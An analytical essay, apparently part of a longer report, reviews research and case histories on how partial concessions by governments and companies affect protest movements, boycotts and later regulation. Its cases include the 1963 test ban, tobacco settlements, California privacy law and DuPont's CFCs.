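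Their first survey covered 332 students during the dispute over fees in Hesse. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness was 4.20 for lawful action such as demonstrations, 2.93 for disruption such as blocking highways, and 1.13 for violence. Students who were angrier, or who believed more strongly that students could stop the fees, were more willing to demonstrate. Those who felt more contempt or more powerless were more willing to use violence, but these feelings explained only 7% of the variation in that willingness, and almost all the students rejected violence.

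Students who thought their movement effective were more willing to block roads and buildings, which was nearly the same pattern as for demonstrating. A partial win that made a movement seem more effective might therefore lead it to escalate to sit-ins and blockades without making anyone more violent.

The link between powerlessness and violence was weaker elsewhere. Among 156 Muslim students in India, contempt predicted sympathy for violence, but a belief that Muslims could overcome their difficulties together made no significant difference. Among 466 British Muslims, those who felt poorly represented in politics were more likely to support violence against military targets, but not violence against civilians. Both groups, like the students in Hesse, answered only one survey each, so support for radical action could have caused the contempt rather than resulted from it. None of the three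 surveys asked about a concession.

Even so, they suggest that the way a partial concession falls short affects how campaigners respond. Campaigners who get a weak law after being consulted may be angry but still think they can improve it. If officials promise a reform and then drop it, campaigners may conclude that nothing they do within the rules will work. Tausch and colleagues' account would predict further lawful protest in the first case and more support for rule-breaking in the second.

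Radical tactics can also separate activists from the people they act for. Becker and Tausch describe a study that followed students in the fees dispute for six months. Students who had taken part in more rule-breaking protest identified less with students as a group at the end. Those who had taken part in lawful protest identified more with the movement against fees. In a follow-up experiment, students imagined demonstrating, blocking a highway or setting fire to a car. Imagining the blockade or the arson weakened their identification with other students only if they had read that few students supported the action.

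A concession could set this process off if it satisfies most supporters. Those who continue with disruptive tactics will then find that fewer people approve, and they may come to see themselves as a separate group. Using formal models and data on mass protests, Hobbs and Onursal (2025) find in *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization* that moderates can restrain radicals from escalating if enough of them are present. In De Vogel and Sun's model, moderates leave first after a promise. Together, the two studies suggest that a concession could leave a smaller crowd that is more likely to turn violent, though neither tested that sequence.

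### Why surveys and protest records disagree

The tokenism experiments and the anger result from Argentina suggest that concessions calm people, but Leuschner and Hellmeier found 40% more protest in the week after a concession. Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement.

Survey respondents report what they intend to do, and saying they would protest takes less effort than protesting. This would not distort an experiment if people exaggerated equally in every group. But someone answering a questionnaire alone can't see whether their friends are going to the protest. In several of the bargaining models, people stay or leave depending on how many others stay, so a small change in each person's willingness could have a large effect on the size of the crowd, or none.

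The studies also cover different people. Most respondents to a survey of the general public seldom protest, while protest records mainly reflect the decisions of organisers. Suppose a movement has 950 occasional supporters and 50 committed activists. Before a concession, 10% of the supporters and 60% of the activists would attend the next protest, a total of 125 people. Afterwards, 8% and 80% would attend, a total of 116. A survey would find a slight fall in willingness to protest. But if the encouraged activists now hold two protests a week instead of one, the number of recorded protests would double.

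The German results partly support this distinction, since students who identified strongly with the movement felt more pride and more anger, and both emotions were associated with further action. Committed members may therefore react more strongly both to what they won and to what they were denied. Showing whether the same is true in Argentina would require comparing people in the experiment there who had protested before with those who had not.

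Reactions to a concession can also change over time. *The forgotten protest dynamics* covers only the short-term effects of a government's first response, and its participants never found out whether the talks led anywhere. A survey of Russia's serfs on the day the tsar announced their emancipation might have found them delighted, but they rebelled once they learned its terms. The German study comes closer to a real campaign because students had time to see their victory put in doubt.

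Finally, a government that makes a concession may also call off the police, and people may then protest more because protesting has become safer. *The forgotten protest dynamics* notes that some earlier research treated accommodation as little more than an absence of repression, including Sabine Carey's study, which found that accommodation increases protest, mostly in autocracies. Leuschner and Hellmeier adjust for violence during the protest, but that doesn't capture how safe people expect the next one to be. In the Argentine experiment, the police stayed away whether the government ignored the protesters or gave in, so greater safety could not have made a concession look more encouraging than being ignored.

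## Voluntary measures by firms and the demand for law

Companies often make concessions before any law requires them. They may stop buying from a supplier, remove a harmful ingredient or publish a safety policy. Economists call this self-regulation, and they call campaigns that target companies rather than governments "private politics". Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite a 2013 estimate that private certification schemes governed 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries. Companies had adopted these schemes partly because activists pressured them.

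A company that voluntarily makes concessions accepts a loss now, usually to avoid a larger one later. The larger loss may come from a boycott or a law, and which one it is affects who benefits from the company's restraint.

### Boycotts with and without a regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, an activist group and a regulator. The firm can adopt permanent self-regulation at any time, and the regulator can impose a rule. The activists can start a boycott, which hurts both them and the firm while it lasts, and can later call it off. The boycott is therefore a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

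If no regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and private politics benefits the activists and harms the firm. If a regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to forestall a law, and private politics instead benefits the firm and harms the activists.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the result reverses. Suppose a law would cost the firm 10 units and be worth 10 to the activists, while a voluntary measure would cost the firm 6 and be worth 6 to them. Without a regulator, the firm would pay nothing if the activists left it alone, so a boycott that forces it to adopt the voluntary measure costs it 6. With a regulator that is 80% likely to pass the law, the firm expects to lose 8. If the voluntary measure prevents the law, the firm saves 2, and the activists get 6 instead of an expected 8. If the law were only 50% likely, the firm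 would expect to lose 5 and would not adopt the measure.

The calculation treats everything the firm loses as a gain for the activists. Egorov and Harstad's model is more realistic because it also includes the administrative costs that self-regulation saves and the delays it causes.

In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad (2013) add that when a regulator is active, activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. Such a boycott can succeed even if the company never gives in, so judging it only by the company's response might wrongly make it look like a failure.

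*Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (LSE USAPP, 2018) predicts that boycotts will work better in competitive industries because customers can easily switch to a similar product, and a firm with thin profit margins can't afford to lose them. In the Brent Spar dispute, Shell's sales at German filling stations fell by 40% at one point, and the company gave in even though governments had supported its plan. Nestlé, which had a dominant position in food and drink, faced more than a decade of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, but they had little success until regulators in many countries stepped in.

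The contrast fits the theory, but the demands also differed. Greenpeace wanted Shell to abandon one disposal plan, while Nestlé's critics wanted the company to change how it sold a product in many countries. Nestlé might therefore have resisted longer even in a competitive industry.

### What voluntary programmes do to support for regulation

Self-regulation can forestall a law only if it changes what voters, campaigners or officials want. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in experiments on all three groups, using voluntary environmental programmes (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018). According to Dana and Nadler, the research covered six environmental issues and proposals as strict as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

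In a study by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The 2017 working paper reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined, whereas the published wording allows that a programme with lower participation may also have some effect.

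The results for activists and officials matter most because they propose and write laws. The experiments measured support for regulation but did not follow any actual bill. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists, and people in more confrontational groups might be harder to satisfy.

Malhotra argues in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that this effect gives companies a reason to do more than the law requires even if their customers don't care. Some evidence suggests that shoppers pay more attention to price than to a company's social responsibility. A company could still benefit from a voluntary programme that cost it sales if the programme prevented a more expensive law.

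Participation in a voluntary programme may matter because a law is more useful when many companies are still causing harm. Consider ten companies that each cause 10 units of harm. A voluntary programme would reduce a company's harm to 6 units, and a strict law would reduce it to 2. The law would impose costs of 50 units on society, whatever the companies had already done.

| Companies in the programme | Total harm without the law | Further harm the law would prevent | Is the law worth its cost of 50? |
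|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 92 | 72 | Yes |
| 7 | 72 | 52 | Yes |
| 8 | 68 | 48 | No |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | No |

Someone who reasoned this way would support the law until eight companies had joined and then oppose it, even though more than half of the original harm remained. Real respondents differ in how much they dislike harm and regulation, so average support would fall gradually as more companies joined.

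This gives companies a collective action problem. Each would like the others to pay to prevent a law, but if too many stay out, the programme may fail and those that joined will have paid for nothing. Industry associations can help organise participation. For example, the American timber industry's association worked with several campaign groups to set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative after activists pressed for the stricter standards of the Forest Stewardship Council.

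### When a company's example raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler ran two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They considered whether a company's action might reduce public support for a law, by suggesting that business was already dealing with the problem, or increase it, by drawing attention to the need for regulation. Their results suggest that announcing such practices can increase support, but that the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They conclude that legislators could usefully publicise companies' endorsements.

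The two teams studied support for different kinds of law, which may explain much of the disagreement. Malhotra and colleagues looked at whether a modest measure reduces support for much stricter regulation, while Dana and Nadler looked at whether a company's adoption of a practice changes support for a law requiring it. If a restaurant chain switches to cage-free eggs, people may conclude that the switch is affordable and that other chains should have to make it too. They may also become less interested in a law that goes much further.

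In the industry of ten companies, the voluntary measure prevents 4 units of harm per company. If people believe it costs 6 units per company, they will oppose a law requiring it, because the law would cost 60 units and prevent only 40 units of harm. Suppose two companies then adopt it, and people learn that it costs only 3. Extending it to the other eight would cost 24 units and prevent 32 units of harm, so people should now support the law. Once all ten companies have adopted the measure, though, a law would do little except keep companies from dropping it later.

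Participation could therefore affect the two kinds of law differently. An announcement by one company shows that a practice is possible and makes its competitors look irresponsible, whereas an industry-wide programme makes the problem seem under control.

Political orientation could matter because people differ in whom they trust. People who distrust environmental groups may take a problem more seriously when an energy company acknowledges it, while those who distrust business may see the same announcement as public relations. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a project to study whether an energy company's recognition of climate change makes its customers and shareholders more accepting of climate science and climate law.

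Officials may respond differently from voters because they also decide how strictly to enforce existing law. Dana and Nadler cite work by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell suggesting that regulators may demand more from a company that has shown itself to be environmentally responsible. If so, a voluntary measure could prevent a new law but lead regulators to treat the company more strictly under existing law.

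No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments change support for AI law. The environmental studies suggest that such an experiment should ask about at least two laws. A pledge by developers to publish their safety frameworks might increase support for requiring every developer to do so, as SB 53 does for large ones, and reduce support for licensing. The experiment should also vary how many companies have made the pledge. A programme that nine out of ten companies join can remove most pollution, but a pledge by nine out of ten AI developers might reassure people much less if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

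### Why a threat can work without a campaign

Activists lack the money and staff to campaign against every company whose conduct they dislike. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) models citizens who fund activists, activists who choose targets, and companies that decide whether to change their conduct before they know whether activists will target them. In the model, "soft" companies are more vulnerable to a campaign than "hard" ones.

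To prevent a campaign, a company has to do enough that an activist who had already chosen it as a target would decide not to go ahead. Activists can't commit to leaving a company alone, which in this case makes companies concede more. Soft companies have to do the most because activists find campaigns against them the most attractive. Some soft companies therefore risk a campaign, perhaps making smaller changes that would reduce its chance of success.

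For example, if there are 20 companies and each activist group can run one campaign, a company has a 20% chance of facing a campaign when there are four groups and a 40% chance when there are eight.

| Type of company | Loss from a campaign | Cost of forestalling it | Expected loss with four groups | Expected loss with eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50 | 15 | 10, so it takes the risk | 20, so it forestalls |
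| Medium | 40 | 5 | 8, so it forestalls | 16, so it forestalls |
| Hard | 0 | Not applicable | 0, so it does nothing | 0, so it does nothing |

Doubling the number of activist groups leads the soft companies to give in before a campaign starts, and the campaigns stop. Baron reaches the same general conclusion, that a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns because more companies change to avoid them. A fall in the number of campaigns after companies make concessions is therefore not good evidence that activists have become weaker or lost interest.

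In Baron's model, radical activists target companies that are harder to influence than those moderates target, and forestalling radicals costs more. Some companies are too hard for any direct campaign to influence, but activists may still be able to reach them through their suppliers or distributors. Baron assumes that companies and activists start without reputations, so his model can't show how one concession changes the next campaign.

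### Activists who cooperate and activists who confront

Activist groups often specialise, with some threatening companies with protests and bad publicity and others offering expertise or an endorsement. When Staples resumed buying from Asia Pulp and Paper, a supplier that critics accused of deforestation in Indonesia, it agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor whether the supplier kept its new forest pledge. The Rainforest Action Network criticised Staples and protested at its stores.

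*Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, which recounts this case, uses a formal model and an online experiment to study how moderate and radical activists affect each other. It builds on the radical flank effect, the idea that a radical group can help a moderate one. A company may concede more to moderates because it fears the radicals or because the moderates seem more appealing by comparison.

Participants in the experiment played one of four roles in a dispute over internet privacy:

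- a cooperative activist, who could endorse one company in return for stronger privacy protection;
- a confrontational activist, who would attack the other company and force it to make concessions;
- a company that already had a basic privacy policy;
- a company that had none.

The two companies competed to work with the cooperative activist, whose endorsement would protect them from attack. They offered more when the confrontational activist could do more harm. A company that would lose 20 units in an attack, for instance, should be willing to offer up to 20 units' worth of privacy protection to avoid it. Cooperative activists gave some of their own resources to the confrontational ones to strengthen the threat.

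Both kinds of activist favoured the company that already had a privacy policy. That company offered the cooperative activist less than its competitor did, but still won the endorsement in more than half of the simulated games that combined participants' choices. The confrontational activist threatened it with a milder campaign. In this setting, adopting a policy early reduced what the company had to concede later.

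The researchers say they designed the experiment to estimate how people behave in these roles, not to test their theory. Under its rules, an endorsement gives protection and an attack always succeeds, so it can't show how often either is true in practice. Participants' perceptions of the activists had little effect on their choices. This supports the threat-based part of the radical flank effect more than the part that depends on making moderates look appealing.

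According to the model, a coalition may benefit from splitting after a partial concession. If moderates work with a company while radicals keep up the pressure, both groups may get more than they would by acting alike. But this depends on whether the two groups want similar changes and whether the moderates can protect the company from at least some of the pressure, since otherwise it has less reason to deal with them. Radicals who think the moderates are helping a company avoid a necessary law may try to prevent the deal.

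Cooperation between activists and firms can also end. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then resumed public campaigning in 2009 after the two disagreed about how to slaughter chickens. PETA thought McDonald's had fallen behind competitors such as Burger King, so a concession that had once satisfied activists may have looked inadequate after other companies did more.

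### Whether companies that concede face more campaigns

The bargaining models in which concessions suggest weakness also apply to companies. Activists may target a company that has given in before because they expect it to do so again. They may instead prefer a company that refuses every request, because it is easier to portray as a villain and helps them recruit supporters.

*Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) combines these arguments, proposing that activists are more likely to target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to earlier demands than companies in between. On this view, the effect of a concession depends on the company's reputation. A very resistant company that makes a few concessions should face fewer campaigns, but a company in the middle that becomes very accommodating should face more.

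An earlier study by the same researchers examined how companies respond to demands rather than how often they receive them. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and measured their receptivity by how they handled shareholders' proposals on social issues. A company can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or make a concession that persuades its sponsors to withdraw it. Gillette made such a concession in 2003 over a proposal on environmental risk, although the rules would have allowed it to challenge the proposal.

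"A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics" (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) found that companies that were often the target of boycotts were more likely to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject. These measures made companies more receptive to later demands. A report gives critics information they can use, and a committee gives independent directors a reason to examine the company's conduct. A company that makes a procedural concession to defend itself may therefore make further concessions more likely.

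Nike is the study's main example. For years it denied responsibility for conditions in factories it did not own. After protests at more than 40 universities that had contracts with the company, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and carried out more than 600 factory audits over the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing an annual social responsibility report and created a board committee with four independent directors. By the time of the study, it had conceded to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had submitted in 20 years.

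Shareholder proposals can influence a company even when they fail. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a 2011 resolution that urged McDonald's to replace its foam cups. Shareholders rejected it, but it attracted enough votes to get the company's attention, and McDonald's began using paper cups in its American restaurants within two years.

The 2015 study does not establish whether receptive companies later receive more demands. Companies had reportedly begun to exclude more shareholder proposals, and McDonnell and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that receptive companies had attracted so many that they restricted access again. Growing public concern about an issue could also explain part of the main result, because it could both cause boycotts and make companies more willing to listen.

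Working directly with activists seems to reduce conflict. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) examines companies' dealings with 136 environmental organisations and finds that collaborating with one group also reduced protests, lawsuits and other conflict with groups outside the partnership. To address selection bias, it uses differences in companies' and activists' willingness to collaborate that did not result from the conflict itself. Collaboration gives activists an ongoing relationship as well as whatever the company agrees to change, so the result may not apply to a company that only announces a new policy.

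Activist groups that partner with a company may criticise it less to protect the relationship, and other groups may do the same because they trust the partnering group or don't want to criticise an ally. A partnership can therefore reduce pressure on a company even if the company meets few of the activists' demands.

Collaborating with a company also exposes activists to its later mistakes, and even to those of its competitors. *Bad Company*, a study by McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Elizabeth Pontikes, reports that groups that had collaborated with the oil and gas industry before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 lost public support afterwards. According to a UC Davis summary of the study, activist organisations then pulled back from every kind of collaboration. An accident at one company may therefore push activists towards confrontation with companies that had nothing to do with it.

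### When firms support a rule

A voluntary measure can also give a company a reason to want a law. Once the company has paid to change its practices, a law requiring the same change will cost it little extra, while competitors that have not changed must pay the full cost. Dana and Nadler cite Vincenzo Denicolò's argument that some companies do more than the law requires to bring about tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs. Observers may not be able to tell at first whether a company is regulating itself to prevent a law or to encourage one.

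Parella's *Levelling the Field Through Transnational Regulation* applies similar reasoning to companies that operate in several countries. A company may face stricter rules than its competitors because of where it operates or because private standards apply only to some firms. An international rule would spread the cost to its rivals. Parella adds that uneven rules alone are not enough to make a company campaign for an international one, and that its interest in one also depends on the extent of its global operations.

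A company may also support a rule it doesn't want if it thinks it can't stop the rule from passing. Supporters often have more influence over the details than opponents. For example, a rule might cost a company 10 units as drafted but only 6 if the company helps write it. Opposing the rule would lower its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and supporting it would raise that chance by the same amount.

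| Chance of the rule if the company does nothing | Expected cost of opposing | Expected cost of supporting and helping to draft | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.8 | Oppose |
| 40% | 3.0 | 3.0 | Either |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.2 | Support |
| 80% | 7.0 | 5.4 | Support |

The company's opinion of the rule is the same in every row, but it moves from opposing the rule to supporting it as the rule becomes more likely. DuPont eventually supported limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and Philip Morris supported federal tobacco regulation. Each company may have changed its opinion of regulation, or it may only have come to think regulation was more likely.

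Companies that are unsure whether a rule will pass can hedge by endorsing regulation in general while objecting to particular clauses, or by supporting a bill while their trade association opposes it. Hedging keeps them on good terms with legislators if the rule passes and leaves them free to resist if it starts to fail. It also makes their public statements a poor guide to what they want, as with SB 53.

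Changes in a rule's prospects can help distinguish these motives. A company that supports a rule only because it seems unavoidable is likely to oppose it again if an election or court ruling makes it unlikely to pass. A company that expects the rule to burden its competitors more than itself has a reason to keep supporting it, and even to spend money on reviving it.

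## Case histories of campaigns and industries that won a part

Case histories can trace events and documented motives for years after a partial concession, but they can't show what would have happened without the concession. The four cases here are well known because something notable followed, so they can't be used to estimate how often each response occurs.

### The test ban of 1963

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. The most important American group campaigning against testing, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), was founded in 1957 and also wanted to end the nuclear arms race. Its British counterpart, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND),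 wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did.

Both movements grew quickly. About 4,000 people set out on the first march from London to the weapons site at Aldermaston in 1958, according to CND, and Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* puts the largest later march at 150,000. In the United States, Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, soon organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities.

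Governments could not agree on a ban on all nuclear tests because they disagreed about inspections. According to an account published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated in December 1962 that he might accept two or three inspections a year, but the talks then deadlocked over inspections. Thirty-four American senators proposed a partial ban instead in May 1963. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* recounts that President Kennedy's science adviser later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with persuading Kennedy to support it.

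The treaty moved most testing underground without reducing it. The table totals the yearly figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* for the five years up to the treaty and the five years after it.

| Country | Tests, 1959–1963 | Tests, 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 153 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 138 | 75 |
| Britain | 2 | 3 |
| France | 9 | 22 |
| China | 0 | 8 |
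| Total | 302 | 337 |

The American increase partly reflects a voluntary halt, under which neither superpower tested in 1959 or 1960. France and China did not sign the treaty. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who thought the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster".

The American movement shrank within months. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in spring 1964 after only 25 came. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

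EBSCO's summary of SANE's history describes the test ban treaty as accelerating a decline in membership. The movement already had problems before the treaty. In 1960 a senator had accused SANE of harbouring communists, and the purge that followed cost it several directors and its student branch. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that the treaty, the calmer situation in Cuba and signs of better relations with Moscow had turned the public's attention elsewhere.

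In Britain the decline began earlier. By the spring of 1963, *The Impasse of CND* (Peers, 1963) was describing a movement in trouble after the Cuban missile crisis. A University of Warwick student poster by Plonka dates the fall in CND's popularity from 1962. CND did not officially register members until 1967, so historians have to rely on the size of its marches to judge its earlier support.

The treaty largely caused visible fallout to fade, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. SANE had recruited people by warning of a poison in their children's milk. Once the superpowers tested underground, the remaining danger was a war that might never happen. But the fading of fallout can't be the whole explanation, because the polls show that people also became less worried about war itself. Boyer suggests other reasons, including enthusiasm for nuclear power and the reassuring theory that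 each side's weapons would deter the other from attacking.

The Vietnam War came too late to explain the first collapse. The major American escalation began in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union disbanded. A few activists switched early, such as a group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. The war better explains why the movement did not recover. When SANE's board met in July 1966, nuclear tests and disarmament were the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In a 1969 poll about the country's most important problems, 63% of Americans mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

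Many people who left the test-ban campaign were therefore still protesting, but about something else. Counting only anti-nuclear groups would show a decline in activism and miss the growth in peace demonstrations.

### American tobacco, 1997–2009

In the 1990s American states sued the cigarette companies to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes, and the companies wanted protection from lawsuits. On 20 June 1997 the companies, a group of state attorneys general and private lawyers announced a deal under which the companies would pay $368.5 billion and accept new public health rules, and Congress would limit their liability in court.

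The deal split health advocates before anyone voted on it. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids joined the negotiations even though colleagues had begged him to stay out, according to the Multinational Monitor. His supporters argued that advocates could not stop the talks and that somebody should represent public health in them. Myers told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that it was impossible to ignore a bill that could save millions of lives.

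The advocates who rejected the deal objected most to the legal protection. A senator who agreed called it unconscionable to deny people "poisoned by tobacco their day in court" and argued that a cap on liability would move money from victims to the industry (Congressional Record, 1998). C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, also thought the public health terms were too weak. The Cato Institute's *Response to Supplementary Questions on the Global Tobacco Settlement*, which opposed Koop and Kessler, lists their demands as stronger FDA powers, much higher cigarette taxes, tighter limits on smoking at work, export controls, and stiffer penalties if youth smoking did not fall as planned.

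In February 1998 twenty health groups joined Koop and Kessler in opposing legal protection for the companies. California Healthline's *Health Groups Unite Against Immunity* describes this as the end of a rift. The unity was fragile, since five groups wrote on the same day that they might still accept some limits on future liability in return for strong health measures. A paper from the White House's Domestic Policy Council described ENACT, a coalition that included Myers's organisation, as generally more moderate than Koop and Kessler.

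ENACT generally supported a bill by Senator John McCain that would have raised cigarette prices and given the FDA authority over tobacco. The tobacco companies, which had agreed to the 1997 deal, spent $40 million on advertising against this stricter version. The Senate defeated the bill in June 1998. Democracy Now!'s *Tobacco Industry Continues to Thrive* attributes the defeat to that campaign, hostile conservatives and election-year politics. It also notes that activists were divided over the bill, but the opposition was strong enough that a united movement might have lost too.

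That November the states and the companies reached a settlement that did not need Congress's approval. It was worth $206 billion and placed some limits on the industry, but it gave the FDA no authority over tobacco. CancerNetwork's *Activists Worry Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much* calls it far narrower than either the 1997 deal or the McCain bill, and reports that the head of the American Lung Association thought it conceded far too much to the companies. But the settlement resolved the states' claims without taking away smokers' right to sue.

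The settlement did not ruin the industry. ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* reports that Philip Morris, the largest company, made $4.5 billion in profit in 2005, 36% more than in 1997. The states had by then received $61 billion and spent less than 8% of it on reducing smoking. These figures don't measure how many people quit smoking because of the settlement.

Philip Morris began to support FDA regulation of cigarettes in 2000. That year, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over cigarettes under existing law. In 2009 Congress gave it that authority, with support from both Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The new law let the FDA set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing, but did not let it ban cigarettes or require the removal of all nicotine. Some advocates distrusted any law that the biggest cigarette company wanted.

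Several motives could explain Philip Morris's change of position. The company kept supporting regulation after the Supreme Court's ruling made it less likely, which suggests it was not merely accepting the inevitable, although it may still have expected Congress to act eventually. A wish to burden its rivals is a better explanation. Philip Morris sold Marlboro, the most popular brand, and restrictions on advertising and new products make it harder for other brands to catch up. Two of its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law. But Philip Morris also faced lawsuits from smokers and had a poor reputation, so it had reason to look responsible even if the law gave it no advantage over competitors.

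It is harder to judge whether advocates were right to reject the 1997 deal. *The “Global Settlement” With the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compared the deal with the laws, settlements and court judgments of the following six years to determine whether it had been a missed opportunity or a dead end. This comparison shows what advocates obtained without the deal, but not how well the deal would have worked or whether the companies would have used their legal protection to resist later rules. Advocates kept the right to sue and waited 12 years for FDA regulation. Judging whether that was the better outcome would require estimating how many lives earlier regulation would have saved and how much the lawsuits changed the companies' behaviour.

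### California privacy, 2018–2020

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign to put a privacy law on California's ballot in November 2018. His initiative would have let people find out what kinds of personal information companies held about them, learn who was buying it, and stop the sale. The California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) records that it would also have made companies more liable for data breaches.

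On 21 June the Associated Press (2018) reported that Mactaggart would withdraw the initiative if legislators passed a similar law within a week, before the deadline for removing measures from the ballot. The initiative qualified a few days later, and a committee approved the new bill the next day, according to Sumagaysay's *Privacy in California* (2018). The legislature passed the bill, AB 375, on 28 June, hours before the deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) reported that Governor Jerry Brown signed it less than two hours after the final vote.

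Both sides had reasons to prefer a statute. California's legislature can amend an ordinary law whenever it has the votes, but it can amend a successful initiative only as far as the initiative's own text allows. A statute therefore let companies that disliked the new law keep lobbying to change it. In *California Governor Signs Sweeping New Privacy Legislation* (2018), the law firm Manatt described the initiative as deeply flawed and the statute as more workable for businesses, and noted that legislators had promised technical amendments before it took effect in 2020. Mactaggart was certain to get a law and avoided an expensive election campaign that he might have lost.

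The sponsors of two other initiatives also withdrew them that week, but negotiators reached no compromise on a measure to let cities expand rent control, and voters rejected it in November. Its defeat illustrates the risk of holding out for a vote, though it doesn't show that Mactaggart would have lost, since voters might have treated privacy differently.

Legislators published their first agreed amendments within months. *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes later changes as a trade-off that Mactaggart and his partners, Mary Stone Ross and Rick Arney, had knowingly accepted. In September 2019 the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, asked Congress for a national privacy law that would override state ones. Congress had not passed one by the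 time Californians next voted on privacy.

Mactaggart announced a second initiative the same month. It would create a state agency to enforce the privacy rules, give people more control over sensitive information such as their precise location, and let legislators amend the law only in ways that furthered its purpose. Voters approved it as Proposition 24 in November 2020, with about 56% of the vote. Ross opposed it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union in California, which objected, among other things, that companies could charge people more for protecting their privacy. The campaign had increased its demands and split, and some opponents of the measure wanted stronger protection than it offered.

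The concession may have encouraged Mactaggart. He had obtained a major law in a week by threatening to go to the voters, so he had good reason to think the threat would work again, as in bargaining models where a concession reveals weakness. He himself said that large companies were trying to weaken the 2018 law and that technology had changed. On this account, he was protecting what he had already won. The limit on amendments supports this account because it removed the main disadvantage of the earlier deal. The new agency is harder to explain this way, since his first initiative had not included one.

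If Mactaggart was only protecting his gains, he might not have campaigned again had companies accepted the first law, but if the concession had taught him how to get more, he probably would have campaigned again anyway. Companies did not accept the law, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. His wealth also made escalation unusually easy, because he could pay people to collect signatures and, unlike most protest movements, did not have to keep supporters mobilized after the first victory.

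The companies may have had reasons besides California's law to appeal to Congress. Strict European privacy rules had taken effect in May 2018, and other American states were considering privacy laws. A company operating nationally would have wanted one set of rules in any case. California's law made the request more urgent by setting a deadline for compliance.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. Smith (1998) estimates that in 1985 it had half of the American market and 27% of the world market, although CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

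In the 1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978 anyway, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. European governments rejected a similar ban. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban, while their European rivals went on selling CFCs for aerosols. DuPont therefore wanted any further rule to apply to its competitors too.

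By 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts in CFCs, and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency said only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut by 2000. It gave environmentalists less than they wanted and was stricter than DuPont thought the science justified. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution.

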